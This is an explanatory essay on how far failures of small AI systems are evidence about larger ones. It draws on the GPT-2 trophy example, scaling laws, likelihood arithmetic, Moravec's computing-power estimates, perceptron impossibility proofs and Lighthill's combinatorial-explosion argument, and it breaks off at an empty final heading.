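# What the failures of small AI systems tell us about larger ones

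## What is being inferred, and the terms needed to discuss it

In January 2020 GPT-2, a language model made by OpenAI, got a very easy sum wrong. A language model is a program that continues a passage of text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus typed a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, stopping at "the total number is". GPT-2 continued with "five trophies". Marcus published the result, with a list of similar failures, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020).

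People who work on AI see failures like this all the time, and they tend to draw one of two opposite conclusions. One, which Marcus drew, is that the method cannot do the task, so the field needs a different method. OpenAI had built no grammar into GPT-2 and no knowledge of objects, space or time, so anything it had of these came from text. Marcus therefore treated it as a test of the empiricist idea, usually credited to John Locke, that experience and learning are nearly all that intelligence requires. He thought the test was generous, since few systems had ever learned from more data. He judged that the idea had failed and that it was time "to consider investing in different approaches". A month later, his *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) described the approach he had in mind, a hybrid that combines learning with stored knowledge, explicit reasoning and internal models of the world.

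The other conclusion is that the method is fine and the system is too small. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The New Yorker in 2019 that GPT-2 "will do amazing things" if it gets enough data and computing power. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He gave the trophy sentence to an advanced version of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, and it answered "three".

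Marcus replied that the chance of a right answer on any given example had indeed gone up, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem, the lack of a model of the world, had gone away. Alexander quotes this reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. Their disagreement was about more than the trophy question. People use a wrong answer to support claims of very different reach: that this one program cannot add one to two, that no program of the same kind can at any size, or that no program of this kind will ever reason as people do, whatever sums it learns to get right. GPT-2's "five" is good evidence that GPT-2 was bad at the sum, and GPT-3's "three" makes it very hard to maintain that programs of this kind can never do it. Neither answer comes near to settling the question about reasoning in general, as Alexander said.

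### Training, size and error

GPT-2 is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its *parameters*, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them.

*Training* is the process that sets the parameters. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) describe it as a loop in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. The parameters start out random. In each pass, the model predicts the next item in a piece of text, such as the word after "the cat jumped on the", a formula scores the prediction, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the parameters. The developers then evaluate the model on text they have held back, because a model that had merely memorised its training text would do well on that text and badly on anything else.

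The score is the *loss*, a measure of the model's prediction error, so lower is better. A language model's loss is low when it gave a high probability to the word or word fragment that actually came next. A loss of 2.76 nats, the usual unit, means that the model gave the correct one a probability of about 6%, taking a geometric average over the text. This is far better than chance, because there are tens of thousands of candidates at each step.

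*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A standard estimate for training a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 2.4 billion parameters trained on 7 billion words and word fragments thus takes about 10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a million times as much, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The older literature more often gives a computer's speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Speed is a rate, so a slow machine can match the total of a fast one if it runs long enough, though in practice people rarely leave a machine running for decades.

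A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to the results of several training runs, that gives loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss.

A *downstream task* is something people want done, such as answering questions or writing code, as opposed to the prediction task used in training. Counting trophies is a downstream task. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict text and hoped that it would gain useful abilities as a result. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that "scaling" is used for two separate claims. The first is that loss falls predictably as compute grows, which researchers can check directly. The second is that new abilities appear as the loss falls. They argue that no result could count against this second claim unless somebody names the abilities in advance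 and says at what size they will appear.

### Three things called "small scale"

Discussions of small systems run together three situations that have little in common beyond the word.

One is the research of roughly 1960 to 1990, when every computer was slow by later standards and nobody had a fast one for comparison. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that the basic methods of deep learning, the family of techniques behind today's language models, already existed in the 1980s. They became effective only in the 2010s, with larger datasets and graphics chips that do many calculations at once. Data were also scarce in the earlier period. The Gradient essay mentions the language networks that Jeffrey Elman and his colleagues described in 1996, which worked with sentences like "cat move" and learned from a body of text 8 million times smaller than GPT-2's. GPT-2 had 40 gigabytes of text, so the earlier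 networks had about 5 kilobytes, or two or three typed pages.

A model can also become small by comparison when a much larger one is built. When Marcus tested GPT-2, he described it as a product of "massive data sets and enormous compute", and by the standards of January 2020 he was right. GPT-2 became small in this sense when GPT-3 arrived with about a hundred times as many parameters. Someone who tests the largest model of the day can compare it with earlier, smaller ones but not with larger ones, and so has no direct way to tell whether a failure comes from the method or from the model's size.

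The third situation is a small model that researchers train today as an experiment, knowing that they or others could train a much larger one. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies networks whose units communicate in pulses, somewhat as nerve cells do. Its largest model has 2.44 billion parameters, more than GPT-2, and was trained to check a curve fitted to still smaller runs. The curve predicted a loss of 2.74, and the measured loss was 2.76. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training, and came within 0.5%. Researchers run such experiments in a series, adjusting the settings by rule from one size to the next so that, as nearly as possible, only size changes. Engineers rely on them to choose between designs before paying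 for a large run.

An inference that is sound in one of these situations can easily fail in another. The history of neural networks is a reason not to dismiss an idea because it did badly on a 1985 computer, but it is no reason to expect that a design which loses to its rival at every size in a careful modern series will later overtake it. It would be just as wrong to use the accuracy of modern forecasts as a guide to the old failures. The 7-billion-parameter model in the experiment by Bu and colleagues was less than twice the size of the largest model used to predict it, whereas Elman's networks and GPT-2 differed by a factor of millions in training data alone.

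### How much a failure counts

How far a failure should lower anyone's opinion of a method depends on a comparison of two probabilities. Philosophers call the rule the law of likelihood, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives a formal statement of it. An observation supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable on the one than on the other, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. Nothing else about them matters. Two probabilities of 90% and 45% make exactly as strong a case as two of 2% and 1%. (Not everyone accepts the rule; the classical school of statistics that goes back to Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects it.)

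In this report, a method is *sound* if it would succeed at some task at large scale, and *hopeless* if it would fail at every scale. A hopeless method will almost certainly fail a small test, but a sound method may fail it too. A small-scale failure is therefore strong evidence against a method only if a sound method would probably have passed the same test.

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that someone starts out 50% confident that a method is sound, and that a hopeless method has a 99% chance of failing the small test. Out of 200 such methods, 100 would be sound and 100 hopeless.

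- If the test is so hard for small systems that sound methods fail it 95% of the time, then 95 sound methods and 99 hopeless ones fail. Sound methods make up 95 of the 194 failures, so confidence after a failure drops from 50% to about 49%.
- If sound methods fail it only 20% of the time, then 20 sound methods and 99 hopeless ones fail. That is 20 out of 119, and confidence drops to about 17%.

The hopeless methods do equally badly in both cases. The whole difference comes from what small versions of good methods can do.

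A long list of failures helps less than one might expect. If sound methods fail 95% of the time, ten independent failures would still leave confidence at about 40%. Ten failures by the same model are hardly independent, because the model's small size may have caused all of them.

The same arithmetic does not support the opposite conclusion, that a method only needs a bigger machine, because in neither case does a failure raise confidence in it. Anyone who believes it must base the belief on something else. Alexander based it on a trend: GPT-3 did better than GPT-2, and he expected later models to do better still. In the second of his Astral Codex Ten posts, he put a 66% chance on somebody producing, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He did not base this forecast on the failures, and wrote that GPT-2 and GPT-3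 had shown neither that this kind of AI can do everything a brain does nor that it can't.

The probability that a small system would fail even if its method were sound is hard to estimate, because "the method is sound" covers many hypotheses. One is that the method starts to work at twice the present size, in which case it might well show some promise already. Another is that it needs a system a million times larger, in which case it would show none yet. The probability of failure depends on how much weight each hypothesis gets, and reasonable people weight them differently. Strict "likelihoodist" statisticians refuse to assign a probability to such a set of hypotheses at all, because they consider it too subjective. Much of the quarrel over GPT-2 seems to be about this probability. Marcus thought that the approach had enjoyed "every advantage in the world", so a sound version should have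 been giving reliable answers by then. Alexander thought GPT-2 was so small, on an admittedly rough comparison with the brain, that we should expect it to reason badly whether or not the method was sound.

The number is partly a matter of judgment, but researchers can get evidence about it by giving the small test to small versions of methods that they already know work at large scale. If those fail as well, the test cannot tell good methods from bad ones at that size. This is easy in modern experiments, because researchers can train an established design alongside the new one. It is mostly too late to do it for the computers of 1970. There is one rough case for the trophy sum, which GPT-2 got wrong and GPT-3, a later and larger model of the same family, got right. This suggests that the sum was a poor test at GPT-2's size, although the version of GPT-3 that Alexander used may have differed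 from GPT-2 in more than size.

Inferring success at large scale from success at small scale takes a separate argument. It depends on how often methods that fail at large scale do well at small scale. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 80% of the methods that will succeed at large scale pass some small test. If just 1% of the methods that will fail also pass, then a pass raises confidence that a method will succeed from 50% to about 99%. If 60% of them pass, confidence rises only to about 57%.

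Scaling laws are the best support for this kind of inference. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held over a millionfold range of model sizes, but they also call the laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which may break down at amounts of compute or data that nobody has tried yet. The laws also predict only loss. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. Getting a particular task right can also be very weak evidence of intelligence. Alexander's example is ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that worked by matching keywords and would greet a user afresh if the user typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation. A second version could keep track of how long the conversation had lasted and ask why the user was saying hello again. That would fix the fault without giving the program anything much like human intelligence.

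## The view that weak computers explain the failures

Scott Alexander defended GPT-2 by arguing that it was too small to reason well, whatever the merits of its method. This kind of defence is much older than language models. Hans Moravec, then a Stanford graduate student working on robot vision, applied it to most of AI in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He called the field's results up to then "embarrassingly sparse", and thought a large part of the reason was that its computers were about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system. He wrote that the shortage was "distorting our work, creating problems where there are none, making others impossibly difficult".

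### The 1976 calculation

Moravec estimated the gap from eyesight. Biologists knew some of the simple operations that nerve cells near the retina perform, such as detecting edges and motion, and programmers had written similar operations for computers. So he could compare how many of these operations a person and a machine each perform per second.

He estimated the computation behind human vision by multiplying three numbers. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a million-pixel image. The visual part of the cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, which suggests about a thousand operations per image. The eye takes in about ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-pixel image.

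The machine was the PDP-10, the mainframe in his laboratory. Even with a tightly hand-coded program, it needed at least ten seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel image is about 16 times larger, so it would take 160 seconds. Matching human vision required 10,000 such operations every second, which made the PDP-10 too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec cut this to 100,000, because a program might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. Even then, the PDP-10 would take about 28 hours to do what human vision does in one second. Programs in interpreted Lisp, a language popular in AI research, would be ten to a hundred times slower still.

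These estimates are rough. Nobody knew whether the cortex computes as densely as the retina, and the cut to 100,000 was little more than a guess. Moravec also made an estimate from the number of neurons in the nervous system and how often each can switch between firing and not firing, and again got a factor of about a million. But his conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures. Even if 100,000 was a hundred times too high, the PDP-10 was still a thousand times too slow to see as people do.

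Moravec explained how a shortage of computing power affects research by comparing AI with the invention of the aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, just as animals show that intelligence is possible. Flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" with a weak engine, and the designer has to get the aerodynamics nearly right before anything leaves the ground. But "with enough power anything will fly", even a roof shingle, and the designer can improve the shape later by learning from bad aeroplanes.

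Moravec believed that AI researchers already knew how to solve most of their problems by brute force, meaning sheer quantity of calculation, but had no machine that could run these solutions. (John McCarthy, his supervisor, called this belief "simply false" in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976).) In Moravec's view, researchers therefore spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". If so, the failure of a vision program on a PDP-10 might mean only that its programmer had not found a shortcut that needed 100,000 times less computation than the obvious method, and perhaps no such shortcut existed. With more computing power, researchers could have run the brute-force methods, compared them by experiment and improved the best ones.

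The history of aviation fits the slogan less well than Moravec supposed. In December 1903 Samuel Langley's full-sized aeroplane, with an engine of about 52 horsepower, fell into the Potomac. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower and a much better control system.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In 1976 Moravec expected the shortage of computing power to end within about ten years, because the price of electronics was falling at least tenfold every five years. The price kept falling, but *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that AI programs gained almost nothing from this until 1990. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout, because laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines, and more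 of them. The figures below come from that paper and from *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of Moravec's book *Robot*.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | about $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid to late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
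| 1990 | low-end personal computer | about $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

By 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper computers, so falling prices began to bring them faster ones. AI programs had about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec wrote that "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting". Programs that could read most printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and ones that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after 100. He also saw a rough progression in thirty years of computer vision, in which 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 to follow a patch of grey shading, and 100 to follow a road.

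Robots were the furthest behind. Moravec (2003) recalled in *Robots, After All* that computer-controlled arms in the 1960s took hours to find and move a few white blocks on a black table, and did it unreliably. Robots hardly improved for decades. Then in the 1990s, they mapped unfamiliar offices, and robot vehicles drove across whole continents with little help.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and more than computer speed changed after 1990. In 1992, for example, Moravec found shortcuts that reduced the computation needed for robots' three-dimensional maps about a hundredfold, a gain equal to nearly seven years of annual doubling in computer speed. Robots also got accurate laser scanners, and he later added a learning process that greatly improved his maps. Speed still mattered a good deal. He had a test version of the mapping program by 1996, but it could guide a robot at a slow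 walk only when personal computers reached 1,000 MIPS. He did not try to work out how much of the progress came from speed and how much from the other changes.

Chess is the better comparison because chess programs had fast machines while the rest of AI was limited to 1 MIPS. From 1960 onwards, IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored computer chess for the publicity. The first full chess program, which ran on an IBM 704 in 1958, "played atrociously", according to Moravec. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS at chess. By the same calculation, a 1 MIPS computer could examine about 60 positions a second. He attributed the improvement over those forty years to "a handful of good ideas", stored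 openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring of positions, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

Chess was also unusually well suited to fast machines. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, so a faster computer lets it search deeper. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, made this objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange between Moravec and his readers. Duch thought the right structure for a program was relatively simple to find in chess, harder in the board game go, and harder still in everyday thinking.

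In the same exchange, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the examples (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting) came from fields many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on computing speed. Those researchers, he said, had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, so progress in chess could not show they were wrong. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious, and needs trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He thereby conceded part of Hanson's point, since a faster computer does not supply that knowledge.

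### Why AI researchers went without

If computing power mattered so much, it is odd that AI researchers put up with so little of it. In 1976 Moravec blamed their attitudes. He thought they could do little about the shortage, and that admitting it might have made AI look impractical and lost it funding. He also suspected that many leading figures, out of snobbery, wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the great achievement is to discover laws, and disdained the idea that AI's problem was engineering and scale.

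By 1998 Moravec gave money as a major reason AI researchers had not used supercomputers, and attitudes as a minor one. He told Hanson that all the funds spent on AI over decades would not have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer, and that nearly all supercomputers were in laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or broke codes. Using one to control a robot would have been absurdly expensive anyway, because a computer that drives a vehicle replaces a driver who costs perhaps $10 an hour, and Moravec put supercomputer time at $500 an hour or more.

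Hanson had pointed out that some AI researchers did use Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors working at once. Moravec had tried one in 1992. He fitted his robot program onto its 4,096 processors in half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, because the processors were slow to pass data to one another. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS. So a computer can have high rated performance but speed up a particular program very little.

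Hanson then asked whether Moravec would accept what seemed to follow, that most AI researchers should be dismissed and their computers given to the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers have ordinary workstations and the price of computing halves every year. Their machines become powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each, at $10 million a year, would have enough power by year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, because many advances depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He also granted that if researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of power, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He still maintained that in the conditions of 1998, computing power determined how fast AI progressed.

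*Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his forecasts had changed by then. In the early 1970s he estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations a second, and he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this in ten years for a few billion dollars. When no such effort appeared, he predicted instead that a supercomputer would reach it in about twenty years. In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to ten trillion, which he expected a $10,000 machine to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he extrapolated from the retina to the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. This raised the figure to 100 trillion, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030.

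The predicted dates slipped partly because nobody paid for the machines, which is not a flaw in the argument. The hundredfold rise in the target for computing power is a bigger problem, because anyone who is free to raise the target can blame every failure on a lack of power. Moravec did at least publish numbers and dates that people can check.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, drew advice for researchers from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In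 a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more calculation beat programs containing expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

Sutton adds to Moravec's argument that most researchers work as if the available computation were fixed, and that building in human knowledge does help for as long as it is. The program with the built-in knowledge does better at first, then levels off, and a more general method overtakes it once computers have improved. In such a case, a small-scale comparison ranks the two in the wrong order, which is worse than an uninformative result.

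He does not claim that every method improves with more computing power. Half of his essay is about methods that stopped improving, and he names only two, search and learning, that seem to scale without limit. Nor does he say that invention is unnecessary, since he writes that massive computation won once "a means was found to put it to good use". His evidence is incomplete because he picked his examples knowing which methods had succeeded, and did not count the general methods that also got more computation and failed.

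Researchers are still learning this lesson from their own setbacks. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) describes spending months at Oxford designing specialised structures for vision networks, until in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute did better. He now believes in what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything", which he traces to Moravec's 1976 essay.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 in response to GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that "once we find a scalable architecture", meaning a network design that keeps working as it grows, simply training larger and larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour. He attributed a weaker form to the company DeepMind, in which compute is important but researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece before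 scaling each one up.

Gwern also explained why a small network might fail at something that a large one can do. A network that learns to predict text picks up the easiest regularities first, such as which letters are common, then which words exist and which of them go together. Most of the loss comes from these regularities, and very little from what people would call understanding. His example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Always getting the pronoun right, rather than guessing, lowers a model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, and a small or briefly trained network may never reach such small gains.

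Arithmetic works in a similar way. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so at first memorising is the easier way to reduce the loss. With enough varied examples, the memorised list would take up more space than the general procedure. If this is right, GPT-2's five trophies were the sort of mistake to expect from a small version of a method that works.

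Gwern did not think the reasoning was enough by itself. It felt to him "too much like a magic trick", and he listed ways it could have been wrong: training might have needed more text than exists, or impossibly large models, or the networks might have been incapable of abstraction at any size. He was persuaded when GPT-3, despite its size, kept to the trend that smaller models had set. On what still larger models would learn, he wrote "I don't know", and added that he knew of nobody who did. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he judged that the hypothesis had held up. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, agrees that bigger models with more compute get better, but warns from experience of training them that scaling is not as easy as it sounds.

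### Power as a necessary condition

Moravec's calculation is a good explanation of why early vision programs failed. Even a sound method would have failed if it needed 100,000 times more computing power than a PDP-10 could supply. But hopeless methods failed too, and the calculation can't be used to tell them from the sound ones.

In the 1998 exchange, Duch called speed "just one necessary condition". He cited the Fifth Generation project, a large Japanese programme of the 1980s that had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, and said "not much came out of it".

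Sutton and Gwern both allow for this. Sutton's claim applies only to search and learning, and Gwern's applies only once somebody has found a design that scales. A failure at small scale cannot show that a method meets either condition. Gwern's evidence that GPT-3's design scales was a series of larger and larger models that kept improving, which nobody could have produced on the computers of 1976.

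Moravec argued separately that enough computing power would lead to success. Evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, in small steps that were each useful to the animal, so engineers should be able to do the same, and faster. This is a fair reason to think that some route exists, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular program is on that route, or that engineers will find it soon after they have the computers.

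One of Moravec's forecasts tested this view. In 2003 he suggested that robots with 10,000 MIPS, which people could program for almost any simple chore, might arrive by 2020. Ordinary personal computers passed 10,000 MIPS well before then, but the robots did not arrive. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) describes robotics as still confined to the factory, while language models write, code and reason well. Moravec had expected machines to master perception and movement first. Gwern wanted to ask him whether his forecasts had given too little weight to training data, better algorithms or people's willingness to spend money. Data seems a likely candidate, since language models could learn from the text of the internet and robots had no comparable record of physical experience.

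## The view that failures reveal a missing idea

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", doubted the conclusions of Moravec's 1976 essay. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a page of notes written that May, he saw "no guarantee" that AI's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even on machines a billion times more powerful. That was a thousand times more power than Moravec had asked for. McCarthy also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if somebody programmed them well enough, so on his view the field did not yet know what to program.

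His one concession was that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, because even if an efficient program exists, researchers with a fast machine may succeed sooner with an inefficient one.

McCarthy used Moravec's own figures to attack the claim that researchers already had brute-force solutions. By those figures, a PDP-10 would take 160,000 seconds, just under two days, to fully process a million-pixel picture, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The faster KL-10 would take about nine hours. If anyone knew the brute-force method, McCarthy wrote, it "should be demonstrable". Moravec could have run it on one photograph and shown people the result.

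This is a good argument, because a program that is merely slow still gets the right answer. Moravec could fairly have replied that at two days a picture, a researcher can try fewer than 200 a year, which is too few to learn by trial and error. Both men would then be right, because the idea would be missing partly because the computers were slow.

McCarthy gave no argument for his doubt about the billion-fold machine, but other critics of the period did argue that certain failures would persist on much larger machines.

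### What a single threshold unit cannot do

The cleanest argument of this kind is a proof of impossibility. A *threshold unit* is a very simple model of a nerve cell. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This task is called *exclusive-or*. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, the unit has to meet four conditions:

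- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- When only the first input is 1, the output must be 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- When only the second input is 1, the output must be 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- When both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights works, so more training, more data or a faster computer cannot help.

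In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved results like this for a larger family of machines. Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron in the 1950s, and perhaps a hundred groups had since experimented with it. Their machines did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the problems became harder. Minsky and Papert observed that performance was not "usually improved much by increasing the size and running time", and they wanted to know why.

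In their version, a perceptron takes a picture made of black and white points as input and processes it in two stages. First, a set of small functions each take some of the points as input and output 0 or 1. Then a single threshold unit computes a weighted sum of these outputs and compares it with a threshold to give the answer. One task they studied was *parity*, which is determining whether the number of black points is odd. (Exclusive-or is parity for a picture of two points.) A perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its first-stage functions uses every point in the picture.

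To see why, suppose a perceptron computes parity even though each of its first-stage functions ignores at least one point. Changing the colour of a point that a function ignores turns an odd picture into an even one, or the reverse, without changing the function's output. This pairs every odd picture with an even one, so each function outputs 1 for exactly as many odd pictures as even ones. The threshold unit's totals therefore have the same sum over all the odd pictures as over all the even ones. But if the perceptron computes parity, the total is above the threshold for every odd picture and for no even picture. Since there are equally many of each, the odd pictures must have the larger sum, which is a contradiction.

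For a picture of 10,000 points, then, the machine will fail to compute parity even with a million functions that each depend on 9,999 of the points. It will succeed with one function that computes the parity of all 10,000, but then that function does all the computation. If the first-stage functions are themselves threshold units, many of them must depend on every point, as Minsky noted in a later online comment.

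All of this applies to machines with that two-stage design. Threshold units arranged differently can compute parity easily. A network with one extra unit can do exclusive-or, which is parity for two points. The extra unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the final unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the extra unit's output, and checks whether the result is more than a half. For a larger picture, an engineer can chain these blocks so that the first compares points one and two, the next compares that result with point three, and so on. Parity for 10,000 points takes 9,999 small blocks, and no block examines more than two values.

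Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that the book had shown "something much less than this". He admitted that it had misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were the heart of the approach. By then other researchers had trained a network with an extra layer to compute exclusive-or, which took 2,232 training cycles. Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that the network learned the task at all or that it learned so slowly.

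Minsky's online comment illustrates how easily people stretch an impossibility result. He was right that *back-propagation*, the standard method for training networks with several layers, refutes none of the theorems, which are mostly about whether suitable weights exist, however they are found. But he also said that a network without loops could tell one connected object from several only if it had about as many layers as the picture has points, though he admitted he had no decent proof. This is false, because a network can first compute which points touch, then which are joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight, and so on. Fourteen doublings are enough for 10,000 points, and each takes about two layers. Such a network would be enormous, with roughly a trillion units per doubling, but it would need about thirty layers, where Minsky expected thousands.

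Papert recalled that he and Minsky, despite their long experience with perceptrons, had sometimes struggled for years to prove an intuition about them or to discover that it was wrong. An expert's feeling that something is impossible is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof.

### The combinatorial explosion

A failure can also persist at any practical size if the amount of work grows so fast that no realistic computer can keep up. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, made this argument in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), after Britain's Science Research Council asked him, as an outsider, to assess AI. He singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, which was researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the *combinatorial explosion*. As a program has more facts to work with, the number of ways to combine them grows explosively.

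Lighthill's clearest case was theorem proving. Programs of the 1950s and early 1960s started from axioms and derived consequences until they reached the target theorem. He reported that the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a program has 35 options at each step, about the average in chess, and examines every possible sequence. There are 35 sequences of one step, 1,225 of two steps, and about 1.5 million of four. Each further step multiplies the work by 35, so the number of extra steps a faster computer can search in the same time is the logarithm of the speed-up divided by the logarithm of 35. A million-fold speed-up adds 6 ÷ 1.54, or about 3.9, steps, so a program that could search four steps ahead can now search about eight. If the solution is thirty steps away, the program would have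 to examine about 10^46 sequences, so the faster machine makes no practical difference.

This is conclusive only for programs that examine every sequence. The task itself may not be hard, because another method may avoid most of the work. For example, in a city laid out as a square grid, 30 blocks by 30, a driver who always heads towards the destination can take about 10^17 routes from one corner to the opposite one. Checking every route to find the quickest would take a very long time. But a program can work outwards from the start, recording the best time to each of the 961 junctions, and find the quickest of those routes without listing them.

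Showing that a task is hard requires proving that every possible method is slow, and such proofs are difficult to find. In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that every computer scientist "knew" that solving *n* linear equations takes something like *n*³ multiplications, but that nobody had any idea how to prove it. That same year the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs only about *n* to the power 2.81, so the *n*³ figure had described only the best method known until then.

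McCarthy made a related objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his response to Lighthill. He said that AI researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that by "heuristic" they usually meant a device for reducing it. One such device, alpha-beta pruning, stops examining a move in a game as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move too bad to choose. The program still picks a move as good as a full search would, and in the best case it can look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

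Lighthill used "heuristic" more narrowly, for knowledge that a program takes from human experience of the problem. He therefore saw the need for heuristics as a serious setback for the more ambitious hopes of AI. But a program can also learn for itself which options are worth pursuing. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A program that tried every possible deduction would never reach the end of a proof that long. Lighthill was right about exhaustive theorem proving, but he was wrong to infer much from it about the prospects for theorem proving by machine.

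McCarthy was not much more accurate about what was missing. In the same review, he expected master-level chess to require more than better tree search, in particular an ability to recognise general patterns of play, but programs reached that level mainly through faster search. He also wrote that most AI researchers thought they had to make progress on how to represent knowledge before programs could get much better at acquiring it. Language models have since acquired a great deal of knowledge from text, though nobody first worked out how they should represent it.

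### The first-step fallacy

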